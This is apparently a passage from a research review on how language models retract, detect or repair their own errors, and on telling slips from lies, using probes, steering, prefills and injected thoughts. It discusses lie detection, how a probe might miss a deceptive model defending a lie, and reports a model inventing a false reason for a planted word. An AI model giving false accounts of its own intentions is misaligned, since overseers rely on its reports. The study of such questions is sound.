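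Counting words that suggest a correction can mislead. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts phrases such as "hmm", "actually" and "instead of" in a model's working, but warns that the total is not a count of real revisions. A chemist who writes "use ethanol instead of water", for example, hasn't corrected anything. Even a change of direction may not be a correction in the relevant sense. A model that writes "maybe it's Sydney... no, Canberra" has considered and rejected an answer it never put forward as true, so the wrong step is neither a slip nor a lie.

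Some models reason in internal vectors instead of text, and their changes of answer look better directed. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) counts such a model as backtracking if one option leads for at least three steps and another then overtakes it and becomes the final answer. This happened on 32% of questions. The model moved to the correct option in 52% of those cases, and it was more accurate when it backtracked than when it did not. In 72% of cases, the option it abandoned was the wrong one that most resembled the question, which suggests that it was getting past a superficial match. A reader who sees only the answer would miss these changes, which are the model's nearest equivalent to Levelt's covert repairs.

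Measurements on the newest models are scarce. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, on problems that require finding the best explanation for some evidence. Backtracking around the middle of a written solution was more common when the final answer was wrong than when it was right. This suggests that a model can backtrack without having found its mistake. It doesn't show that backtracking is harmful, because hard problems may cause both the backtracking and the failure.

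In another of their tasks, models received evidence about a cyberattack in four to six instalments and named the likely culprit after each one, with their reasoning mode switched off or set to its minimum. In 78.5% of 400 runs, the model gave the same name every time. It moved from a wrong first answer to a right final one in seven runs, and from right to wrong in two. Because each instalment brought new evidence and another request for an answer, the task measures how readily models abandon a first guess, not how often they correct errors unprompted. An automated judge scored both sets of results, and the team did not systematically check its reliability. Tsui's comparison would show more clearly whether these models fail to correct mistakes that they have the knowledge to catch, but it requires writing the beginning of the model's reply, which most commercial models do not allow outsiders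 to do.

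## Does a model retract an answer because it believes the answer is false?

For short factual answers, it seems so. Yang and Jia found that three small open models retracted answers mainly when a probe of their internal states scored those answers as wrong. But the probe often scored a wrong answer as right, even when the same model contradicted that answer in a separate exchange. Many of the errors that models don't retract may therefore be neither slips nor lies.

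### Answers that the model itself contradicts

Yang and Jia used two kinds of question that models often get wrong. One asks for someone with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. The other asks for the child of a little-known parent, such as "Name a child of Joe Jackson". Models are much better at naming a celebrity's parent than at naming the parent's celebrity child, so they can often recall a fact in one direction but not the other.

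The researchers asked each model about its own answers in new conversations, as in the Hillary Clinton example. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies conflicted with the original request. A model that had named Clinton might give Chicago as her birthplace. For comparison, the researchers also kept correct answers that the model's replies supported.

They then showed the model the original question again, with "Hillary Clinton" at the start of its reply, and let it continue. The model had produced the wrong answers itself, so they are closer to natural errors than the altered sums in *Self-Correction Bench*. Another model judged whether the continuation acknowledged that the answer was wrong, and it agreed with human readers in 77 of 80 cases.

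Retraction recall is the share of wrong answers that a model takes back. Retraction precision is the share of the answers it takes back that are wrong. The last two columns of the table show recall after steering.

| Model and questions | Precision | Recall | Recall, steered towards "wrong" | Recall, steered towards "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, birthplaces | 90.1% | 25.8% | 92.7% | 0.7% |
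| Llama3.1-8B, parents | 77.2% | 14.8% | 76.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, birthplaces | 88.2% | 11.2% | 83.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, parents | 96.7% | 2.9% | 70.0% | 0.9% |
| Olmo2-7B, birthplaces | 98.8% | 13.2% | 76.2% | 0.2% |
| Olmo2-7B, parents | 88.2% | 1.5% | 74.2% | 0% |

Without steering, the models rarely retracted answers, but the ones they did retract were usually wrong. Llama's rates on the birthplace questions correspond to retracting 155 of 601 wrong answers and 17 of 601 right ones. A larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model retracted 53.0% of its wrong answers with similar precision, so results from small models may understate how often models retract.

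The wording of the question also affected how often Llama retracted its answers. Starting with "Can you name" instead of "Name" raised its retraction recall on the birthplace questions from 25.8% to 46.1%, and adding "Just name one" lowered it to 5.8%. An instruction to be brief seems more likely to discourage comment than to change what the model believes, so belief can't be the only factor in whether it retracts an answer.

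Llama also tended to stop too soon to retract anything, ending its reply right after the name in 74% of the birthplace examples. Adding the word "is" after the name forced it to continue, and its recall rose to 57.4%. But this made almost no difference on the parent questions, and Qwen and Olmo retracted even less often than Llama even though they seldom stopped after the name.

### What the probe picks up

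A model that answers "Hillary Clinton" and doesn't retract it might believe the answer at that moment, or it might represent the answer as wrong and leave it uncorrected, which would be closer to lying. Yang and Jia used their probe to distinguish these cases. They had trained it on 2,400 general quiz answers, none of which involved retraction, so it could not have just learned to recognize a model's state before a retraction.

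The probe was poor at separating the models' own right answers from their wrong ones, but from about the middle layers onwards it was much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. The models were more likely to retract answers with low scores. This supports the first explanation, that the models mostly failed to retract wrong answers because they believed those answers were right.

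The model's uncertainty doesn't explain which answers it retracts. The spread of its probabilities while it wrote an answer predicted retraction with a score of 0.518, where 0.5 is chance. Yang and Jia also sampled five answers to each question, and an answer's rarity among them predicted retraction with a score of 0.533.

The rarity result is relevant to slips because a rare answer may be one that the software picked by chance. Llama took back rare answers barely more often than its usual ones, although one might expect a larger difference if they were slips. But rarity among five answers is only a rough sign that an answer was picked by chance, because a question with many plausible answers also produces varied answers.

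### Making a model doubt its answer

The probe shows only that low scores and retractions are correlated. To test whether one causes the other, Yang and Jia steered the models at the last token of each answer, using a vector derived from the same quiz answers. Steering towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, and steering towards "right" cut the retraction rate to nearly zero.

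Steering did not make the models better at finding errors. Llama's precision on the birthplace questions fell from 90.1% to 51.6%, which means it took back about 87% of its right answers along with 93% of its wrong ones. This would be expected if the vector changed the model's belief and the model acted on that belief regardless of the facts. Even when the prompt told the model to name just one person, steering raised recall from 5.8% to 89.0%.

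A sceptic could say that the vector represents an expected correction rather than a belief that the answer is wrong. In ordinary writing, people often reject false answers right after they appear, so a model might represent falsehood and an upcoming correction in similar ways. Yang and Jia also chose the steering strength by testing settings on ten wrong answers and looking for natural-sounding retractions. At higher strengths, Olmo often wrote "Nope" straight after the name, which looks more like a verbal habit than a judgement.

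But besides adding words of denial, the milder steering made the models less likely to stop and more likely to write further facts about the person, such as a birthplace, which could then expose the error. Yang and Jia also built a vector from Llama's own retractions on the birthplace questions. It produced fewer retractions than the vector from general quiz answers, on both the parent questions and the birthplace questions it came from, and many of the retractions it did produce were awkward. If retraction were just a habit of phrasing, one would expect the vector built from retractions to work best.

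The effect also extended to arithmetic. Yang and Jia took 188 maths problems that Llama had got wrong and steered the model around the point of its first mistake. It reached the right answer in 37.8% of cases when they steered towards "wrong" and in 17.6% when they steered towards "right". Some of the improvement must therefore come from disturbing the solution in any way, while about 20 percentage points are due to the direction itself.

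### How the doubt reaches the next words

When a model computes the word after "Hillary Clinton", it draws on the tokens already in the text. Attention weights set how much it takes from each token, and value vectors carry the content it takes. Steering towards "wrong" changed both the weights and the vectors and made the model draw more heavily on the name it had just written.

To find out which change mattered, the researchers copied one component at a time from a steered run into an unsteered one, a method called patching. They added "is" after the name so that the model could not simply stop. With "is" added, Llama's recall on the birthplace questions was 57.4% without steering and 97.2% with it. Copying the attention weights that had changed most raised recall only to 59.4%, but copying the value vectors raised it to 97.8%. On the parent questions, copying the value vectors raised recall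 from 14.3% to 55.7%, while full steering raised it to 82.3%.

So the model's representation of the answer changes more than its attention to the answer. This makes it less likely that models miss their errors merely because they don't attend to them. A model can attend to the name "Hillary Clinton" when it writes the next word, but its representation of the name may contain no sign of a mistake.

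### Training a model to judge its own answers

Yang and Jia also fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on a small set of examples, adding "is the correct answer" after right answers and "is not the correct answer" after wrong ones. Llama's recall rose from 25.8% to 84.5% on new birthplace questions and, after separate training on parent questions, from 14.8% to 90.3% on new parent questions.

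On the birthplace questions, the gain came with a drop in precision from 90.1% to 78.2%. The trained model rejected about 24% of its right answers, compared with 3% before training. It had also learned to give a verdict on every answer, as if it had been asked to check each one, so its retractions are less spontaneous than the original model's.

After training, the original probe was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The original steering vectors still worked, raising recall on the birthplace questions to 100% or lowering it to 28.5%. Yang and Jia conclude that training made the model's momentary beliefs more accurate and preserved the link between belief and retraction. If that is right, a trained model retracts more because it believes more of its wrong answers are false, not because it has become more likely to retract answers it already believed were false.

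### Which internal state should the repair test use?

Suppose a model names Clinton, the probe scores the answer as right, and the reply ends there. Judged by its stored knowledge, the model has said something it represents as false and has not retracted it. An observer who took the missing retraction as unwillingness to correct the error would call it a lie. But if we judge by what the model believed when it answered, it took the answer to be right and had no conflict to detect. Its false belief was honest, though brief, since it will say Chicago as soon as someone asks where Clinton was born.

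People have beliefs like this too. Those who answer "two" to the question about Moses and the ark usually know about Noah, but aren't using that knowledge at the time. The error about Clinton likely comes from her association with New York, which she represented in the Senate. In both cases, the speaker says what they meant to say and isn't trying to mislead.

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes when making it, so the test should use what the model believes at that moment. This rules out many errors as lies before anyone has to look for a correction, but it also makes the test depend on probes to measure belief.

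*Honest but Wrong* (2026) holds that a sincere but false assertion raises no issue of honesty when the speaker makes it, but points to norms that can require the speaker to correct it later. American lawyers, for example, must correct a false statement of material fact that they have made to a court. A model that names Clinton, says two turns later that she was born in Chicago, and never returns to its first answer would violate such a norm without having lied.

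Even when the probe's score is low and the model retracts, the answer may not have been a slip. Yang and Jia read the model's state at the end of the answer, after the whole name is written. The model may have represented Clinton as the wrong answer while it was writing her name, or only once it processed the finished name. The second case is a quick change of mind, like that of a travel agent who remembers Canberra halfway through her sentence. Yang and Jia also suggest that their probes may pick up awareness of error rather than truth. Whether models have a separate signal for awareness of error needs its own evidence.

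One would expect a lie to have a low score and no retraction. But these questions gave the models no reason to mislead, so the results don't show how belief and retraction are related when a model lies.

### An earlier attempt to classify the mismatches

Before Yang and Jia, researchers were more interested in cases where the probe was right and the model's answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues studied two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In their example, a model asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 70%, while a probe gives a 90% probability that "yes" is incorrect. They sorted disagreements like this into three classes:

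- confabulation, where the model gives a wrong answer with confidence but the probe is unsure;
- "deception", where the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right;
- heterogeneity, where the model and the probe do well on different questions.

They used the word "deception", in quotation marks, because earlier papers had used it, and did not claim that the models intended anything. In their view, a confident disagreement is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and say another.

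Such disagreements were rare in two of their three sets of questions. They were common only in CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, where GPT-J's own answers were right 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing, and the probe's were right 71.0%. Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt might well have changed this result, so much of the apparent "deception" could have come from how they worded the questions. On a set of science questions, combining the model's answers with the probe's gave 90.5% accuracy, higher than either alone. If the model had been hiding the truth, its answers would have added little to the probe's, so this result fits better with the model and the probe being two imperfect sources of information.

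The Clinton answer doesn't belong in any of the three classes if the probe and the output both indicate that it is right. The conflict appears only when someone asks a separate question. Liu and colleagues asked how well probes track the truth, which a researcher can check against an encyclopedia. Yang and Jia use the probe to infer what the model believes, even when the belief is false, and nobody has an independent record of a model's beliefs to check the probe against.

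### Do truth probes read belief at all?

A probe may detect something that only correlates with truth in its training examples. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an existing probe and tested it on negated sentences. Using the model's last layer, the probe correctly classified 82.6% of scientific statements such as "The earth orbits the sun", but only 40.8% of negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original statements and some negated ones on another subject to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to only 52.6%, so the probe had not found a general representation of truth.

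Later work traces part of this problem to the choice of layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on the same Llama model that Yang and Jia used. They trained the probes on simple statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. The probes got the negated statements almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10 but worked well in the middle layers. Yang and Jia steered layers 6 to 14, which overlap the unreliable range. Their examples were names and short answers, not negated sentences, so the flaw may not have affected them, but their vector could still represent something besides correctness.

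Surrounding text can change the readings too. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that probe scores often shifted with context that should have made no difference. The shifts can be large in long conversations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed a discussion in which a model comes to claim that it is conscious. By the end, the true answers to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" were on the side of the probe that had originally marked false answers, while answers about basic science stayed roughly where they were. When the model played both sides of an argument about consciousness, the readings shifted back and forth as it switched roles.

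Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role play rather than a change in what the model believes. They also found that steering along the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Yang and Jia avoided much of this difficulty by reading the model's state just after a one-line question. It would be harder to avoid when classifying "Sydney, the capital" in the middle of a two-week itinerary.

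But role play doesn't always move the readings. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a large Llama model on examples of historical figures such as Darwin speaking in character. They then scored false claims that the figures would have accepted, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The training raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. When challenged, the model stood by the claims 14.2% of the time, which is consistent with it never having believed them.

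A more thorough method of character training raised the probe's score by only 0.124, but the model was then much more willing to defend the claims, standing by them 62.3% of the time. So belief, as the probe measures it, can't fully explain whether a model gives up a claim, at least when someone challenges it.

Researchers also disagree about whether models use the directions that probes find. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports some directions that separate true from false across many subjects and others that work in only one. Steering along a general direction made answers slightly worse, whereas steering along specific ones improved them. Yang and Jia's vector came from factual quiz questions and worked on other factual questions, so it may be one of the more specific directions. Ying and colleagues also found that probes trained on ordinary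 facts did little better than chance when a model changed its answer to agree with a user, so a probe that predicts retraction in a quiz may fail in such cases.

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for deciding whether an internal state represents a belief. Roughly, the state should track the truth (accuracy), fit with the model's other beliefs (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity) and affect what the model does (use). Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied these criteria and found that large models did well on accuracy and use, and moderately well on coherence. They conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, including one that requires only that a state play a minimal version of the role that beliefs play.

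By these standards, Yang and Jia's best evidence concerns use, since changing the state changed what the models did. Their evidence is weakest on coherence, because a model that takes Clinton to be a right answer and then gives her birthplace as Chicago has inconsistent states. One could conclude that the probe isn't detecting a belief, or that models have beliefs that depend heavily on the question. People's beliefs are sometimes inconsistent too, so the conflict alone doesn't show which conclusion is right.

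For the repair test, a probe score is reasonable evidence of momentary belief if the researcher has validated the probe on similar answers in a similar context, but it is not enough on its own to show that a particular answer was a lie. Cooney (2026) similarly concludes in *Did you lie?* that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

Most of these probes also have only two categories, so they place every answer somewhere between right and wrong. A middling score for Clinton could mean that the model had conflicting information about her, or that it named a famous New York politician with no view about where she was born. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) trains probes with more than two categories. If one of those categories reliably picked out statements on which a model has no view, it could help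 separate indifference from false belief, which a missing retraction cannot do.

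## Can a model tell that an output was wrong or unintended?

A model can to some extent tell that an output was wrong or unintended, at least when someone asks. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, rejected about a third of its wrong trivia answers when researchers told it to check them. When asked about a random word that a researcher had put in its reply, Claude Opus 4.1 typically answered that the word was unintended. A model would need both abilities to recognize a slip, which is wrong and unintended, but neither result shows that it would report one unprompted.

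A travel agent who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital might say "Sydney" as a slip or as a lie. Either way, she contradicts her own belief, but she means to say "Sydney" only if she is lying. We can also sort other statements by whether they contradict the speaker's belief and whether the speaker meant to say them.

| | The speaker represents it as true | The speaker represents it as false |
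|---|---|---|
| It matches what the speaker was set to say | Sincere statement, even if mistaken | Lie, or a line spoken in a role |
| It departs from what the speaker was set to say | Slip that lets out the truth, such as "cellar" | Slip that the repair test is meant to find |

A signal that an output is wrong would flag both slips and lies, so telling them apart also requires a signal that the output was unintended.

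### Doubting an answer after preferring it

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, gives "Sydney" a probability of 60% and "Canberra" 40%, and so answers "Sydney". If it then checks the answer against those same probabilities, "Sydney" is still more likely. The model can be unsure of its answer, but it has no grounds for preferring the other one. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) use a term from decision neuroscience, first-order confidence, for confidence that comes from the same signal that picks the answer. They argue that a purely first-order system cannot conclude that it made an error.

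That is strictly true only with two candidates. If "Sydney" had 40% and two other cities had 30% each, the system could infer that its answer was more likely wrong than right, but not which city to name instead.

A second-order system evaluates its finished answer using a signal partly independent of the one that produced it. Kumaran and colleagues compare the two signals to recall and recognition. Someone trying to remember an actor's name may come up with the wrong one, then recognise that it isn't right. The evaluation can differ from the choice because it starts from the finished answer and measures how well that answer fits the question.

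The argument also assumes that the model gives the answer it rates most probable. If the software picked a less likely word by chance, the original probabilities would be enough to detect the error. A first-order system could therefore catch that kind of slip, but not one where a strong association had made "Sydney" the most probable answer.

### Gemma's verdicts on its own answers

Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 7,227 trivia questions. It gave a short answer to each, without reasoning, and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The software always took the most probable token, so none of the errors came from chance. In a new prompt, Gemma then saw the question and its answer and had to say whether the answer was correct, using only Y or N. Finally, it saw its verdict and gave a second answer.

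Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right at the first attempt. When checking, it endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The researchers summarise how well it told them apart with a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed)

Here z(p) is the value below which a proportion p of a standard normal distribution falls. A model that endorsed right and wrong answers equally often would have a d′ of 0, however often it said yes. Gemma's d′ was 1.67 (the rounded percentages give about 1.59). It could distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but was strongly biased towards saying yes.

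Because of that bias, Gemma's rejections are more informative than its endorsements. On these figures, it rejected roughly 570 wrong answers and 110 right ones, so about five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong. But it also endorsed some 1,200 wrong answers. If Gemma had left those errors uncorrected in ordinary conversation, that would not have been evidence of concealment, because it accepted them even when told to check.

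The prompt asked Gemma for a verdict, so its rejections of its own errors are not spontaneous repairs. They are still hard to explain with first-order confidence, because among the wrong answers, the probabilities Gemma had given its answer tokens did not predict which ones it would reject, whereas its stated confidence did.

Kumaran and colleagues measure such predictions with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen answer Gemma endorsed has a higher score than a randomly chosen answer it rejected. Chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1. The AUROC was 0.481 for token probabilities and 0.737 for stated confidence.

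### A judgement before the question

Gemma's activations predicted its verdicts much better than outward signs such as its stated confidence and token probabilities did. In the checking prompt, a line break separated the answer from the request to verify it. Activations at the line break can reflect the question and the answer, but not the request, which comes later. A probe of these activations reached an AUROC of .958 at predicting which wrong answers Gemma would endorse, while the best combination of outward signs reached .715. A classifier that used only the words and lengths of the questions and answers predicted the verdicts little better than chance.

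For the repair test, the timing matters more than the score because it suggests that a model can evaluate an answer before anyone asks it to. The model may therefore detect errors spontaneously even when it reports them only if asked. However, the prompt labelled the text "Question" and "Your answer", and a model may not evaluate its text in the same way after an error like "Sydney, the capital" in the middle of an itinerary.

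The .958 measures how well the probe predicted Gemma's verdicts, not how well Gemma's internal state identifies errors. Every answer in that comparison was wrong, and for most of them the internal state predicted that Gemma would endorse the answer. This agrees with Yang and Jia's finding that models often fail to retract a wrong answer because they represent it as right. But because the researchers trained the probe on verdicts, it could not have revealed a case where Gemma represented an answer as wrong and endorsed it anyway. If a deceptive model planned to defend a lie, a probe trained this way might predict the defence without detecting the lie.

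Stated confidence also may not mainly reflect whether an answer is true. Adding it to token probabilities raised the AUROC for predicting Gemma's verdicts across all answers from .668 to .832, but on its own it was no better than token probabilities at predicting whether the answers were right (.74 against .76). A follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer, while token probabilities track the evidence and correctness. A liar can be very ready to commit to a false answer, so readiness to commit is a poor measure of what a model believes.

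Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma uses the information at the line break with a patching experiment on 1,000 questions. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, which removed the information about which answer Gemma was judging, and d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in layer 30, raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. But erasing the line break's information from an otherwise intact run made no difference. The last token of the answer seems to carry much of the same evaluation, so the line break is sufficient for error detection but not necessary.

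Detecting an error is different from having the right answer. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed, but only about a third of the changes in each group produced a right answer. The researchers trained another probe at the line break to predict which of 856 changes would succeed. It did so only weakly, scoring .614 compared with .475 for the outward signs. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, the scores were .774 and .568. A model that says "that's wrong" and then offers another wrong city could therefore have really detected the first error.

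Gemma was better at rejecting false answers written by another model than at rejecting its own. The prompt called the other model's answers "the candidate's answer", and d′ ranged from 2.57 for plausible ones to 5.08 for absurd ones. This resembles the blind spot in *Self-Correction Bench*, but the comparison here isn't as clean. Gemma's own errors are, by selection, the wrong answers it found most convincing, so they would be harder to reject even if they were attributed to another model.

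### A sum the model can do but not check

A model can compute the right answer and still not use it to check a wrong one. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models worked solutions to problems such as adding 5 apples to 8, and tested whether the models judged each solution valid. Some solutions contained one wrong number. For example, one might state that 5 + 8 = 16 but conclude that Jane has 13 apples. Others repeated the mistake and concluded that she has 16.

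The weakest model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, was given pairs made up of a solution with one wrong number and the same solution without the error. It judged about 60% of these pairs correctly, but only 12.39% when the wrong solution repeated the mistake, because it usually classified that solution as valid. All four models had great difficulty with repeated mistakes, although they got every sum right when they had to complete it themselves.

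Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the problem to certain attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. These heads, which they call consistency heads, respond to whether the digits in the sum match those in the conclusion. The researchers gave a model a solution with the same mistake in both places, but replaced the activations of a few consistency heads with ones from a solution whose numbers didn't match. This changed the model's verdicts. The models were comparing one part of the text with another, not with the correct sum.

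The models also check the numbers in their middle layers, before the correct sum becomes readable in higher ones. Each layer can draw only on the layers below it, even when it attends to earlier tokens, so the check has no access to the sum. To provide that access, the researchers took Qwen's activations from layer 22 and added them to layer 1 at the next digit. They report that this improved accuracy on repeated mistakes by around 81%.

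This seriously complicates the use of probes to detect lies. A probe of the upper layers could find the number 13 while the model calls 16 correct, which would look like concealment even though that information never reached the part of the model that checks the answer. The model would also be unlikely to correct this error spontaneously, so it could fail the repair test without any aim to mislead.

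The planted mistakes and small models limit how far this result extends. But it shows that models may detect errors only by comparing an output with the surrounding text. If so, they would miss the error in an itinerary that called Sydney the capital of Australia on each of its fourteen days.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

It is harder to test whether a model can tell that an output was unintended, because researchers need something to count as the intention. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested this with Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread". The next message asked if the model had meant to say that or if it was an accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

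The models could have reached that answer in two ways. A model might reread the sentence, infer what it would probably have said, and find that "bread" is an odd choice, which anyone with the transcript could also do. Or it might use its activations from before the reply, which contain its prediction of what it was about to say. Only the second method would compare the output with something like an intention.

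To tell these apart, Lindsey altered the model's earlier activations but left the transcript unchanged. Lindsey computed a vector for "bread" by taking the model's activations when asked to talk about bread and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then added this vector while the model was processing the original sentence, before the word "bread" appeared in its reply. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason it had come to mind.

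Lindsey repeated the experiment with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and measured how often the model said the word was an accident. Adding a vector for the matching concept before the reply reduced this rate compared with adding no vector and with adding one for an unrelated concept. Adding the matching vector later, while the model was being asked whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect.

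The effect varied with the layer and the strength of the vector, and it was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. In a different task from the same study, Opus 4.1 had to report whether someone had injected a thought into its activations and name the thought, and it succeeded about 20% of the time. Performance on the two tasks peaked at different layers, which suggests that they rely on different mechanisms.

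Lindsey's experiment is the error-detection result that comes closest to what the repair test needs. Levelt's monitor compares speech with the intended message, and the experiment suggests that some models can make a similar comparison. A planted word can also stand in for one kind of slip, in which the software picks an improbable word by chance, because the model receives the same text and has the same earlier activations in both cases. A lie should look different, since if a model had planned to say "Sydney", its output would match its plan.

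But if habit had already made "Sydney" the model's prediction, the plan and the output would still agree, and the model could honestly say that it meant "Sydney". The experiment also shows how easily a report of intention can be wrong. Opus said it had intended a word that it hadn't chosen and gave a false explanation, so its report alone can't settle whether an output was a slip.

### Is the model consulting a plan?

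Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) later looked for a similar check in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They used open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food", and more specific ones, such as "Describe haggis". When they sampled 50 replies to each open-ended request, Llama tended to return to the same few topics far more than the version without conversational training. Llama seemed to have settled on a topic before writing the first word.

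The researchers then told Llama to answer a request and report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer (a prefill). Llama stores information about each token in the user's message and uses it to process later tokens. The researchers replaced the information stored from the open request with the information stored from the specific one.

When Llama had chosen its own food, the swap could make it report a prefill that had never happened. This worked in all eight subject areas, though not at every point where the researchers tried it. The swap also worked in reverse. In five areas where Llama reliably detected prefills, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99% after an opening such as "Haggis is". Swapping in the information from the haggis request lowered that probability to below 1% in four areas and to 16% in the fifth.

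Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored information as Llama's intention, but it came from a message that asked for haggis, so it would include the user's request as well as any plan. A simpler explanation is that Llama infers a likely prefill from the mismatch between a request for haggis and an answer about pizza, without using a plan. This objection applies less to the "bread" experiment, because nobody had asked about bread. In a companion experiment, Claude models could also copy a sentence word for word while reporting a concept that Lindsey had injected over it, so an injection doesn't necessarily overwrite what the model has read.

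The timing of the Llama result is evidence against spontaneous repair. The swap changed Llama's verdict even when the researchers made the swap after the answer was finished, just before Llama began to assess it. Llama therefore seems to compare its answer with its plan when someone asks it to, not while it is writing, so it could make a slip without ever running the check that would reveal it.

However, Llama's probabilities for the next word did become more spread out after an opening that didn't match its chosen topic. The model also represents how surprising the latest token was, and steering it towards greater surprise spread them out too. But this signal played no part in the explicit reports of prefills. When the researchers applied only the part of the swap that involved surprise and uncertainty, the verdict didn't change, while the rest of the swap reproduced the full effect. The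 automatic signal makes Llama less certain about how to continue, but this is not the same as recognising that it has said something it didn't mean.

### Introspection or a sense that something is odd

Several teams have repeated Lindsey's experiment on injected thoughts. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection held up across different prompts with no false positives, and that it depended largely on the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) also replicated the detection result, in large open models, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. But those models often detected that something was unusual and could not identify it, and they guessed common, concrete words such as "apple".

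*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections accurately but questions what the detection consists of. A model might represent its own state, or it might just respond to an irregularity and report it. Similarly, a driver who hears a strange noise can say that something is wrong with the car without knowing anything about the engine.

This objection is weaker against the "bread" experiment. If Opus were only responding to an irregularity, an unrelated concept should have had much the same effect as "bread", and it didn't. The result still doesn't show that Opus represents the word as something it intended. Lindsey suggests a fairly simple mechanism, in which attention heads measure how likely the reply was given the earlier activations. That would be enough for the repair test, which requires the model to compare its output with its plan but not to reflect on the plan.

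Models could also have learned to disown strange words by imitating human apologies. But research on much simpler systems suggests that a system can learn to compare its plan with its output without human examples. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained small agents, which began with no language, to cooperate by exchanging symbols. When the environment echoed each agent's message back to it, the agents learned to detect mismatches between the message they had intended to send and the one that came back. These agents are very different from language models, so the result shows only that the demands of a task can produce such a check.

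### Disowning words and departing from them

In less artificial conversations, models use many clues to judge whether they wrote something, and some have nothing to do with intention. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) showed models records of work on software problems and asked whether the earlier messages were their own. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim the successful attempts than the failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the researchers' software had left in the text. A model that says "I didn't mean that" about a mistake may likewise be responding to the failure rather than to any record of what it intended.

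The same researchers ran a more controlled test with harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose indie games or blockbusters. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. Then they inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into its reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier turn. When asked later, Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was, and never disowned unaltered text. More detailed questioning raised detection to as much as 95% for inserted reasoning, so the lower figures partly reflect how the researchers asked.

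Wang and colleagues also recorded whether each model returned to its usual preference as it continued. In one example, after a passage praising blockbusters, Opus 4.5 said that its own view leaned towards indie games. This is much closer to spontaneous repair than a verdict given on request is, although the system prompt had told the models they could flag inserted text.

Whether models returned to their own preference was largely separate from whether they recognised the inserted text. Differences in style mainly affected whether models disowned the text, while conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they departed from it. When the insertion was in its reasoning, Opus 4.5 went back to its own preference in 25% of cases while still claiming the text as its own, much as people's eyes can correct course without their noticing an error. When the insertion was at the start of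 the reply, the opposite mismatch was more common. In 28% of cases, Opus went along with the inserted preference but said, when asked, that the words weren't its own. If its check runs only on request, as Llama's seems to, it may not have detected the tampering until it had finished writing.

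## What happens when a model notices an error but keeps repeating it?

Sometimes a model identifies its own error, repeats it, and still gives the wrong answer. The best-documented cases come from the training of Anthropic's Claude models. In the case Anthropic describes most fully, the model pointed out its mistake several times and wrote the right answer more than once, but kept going back to the wrong one.

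### Twenty-four and forty-eight

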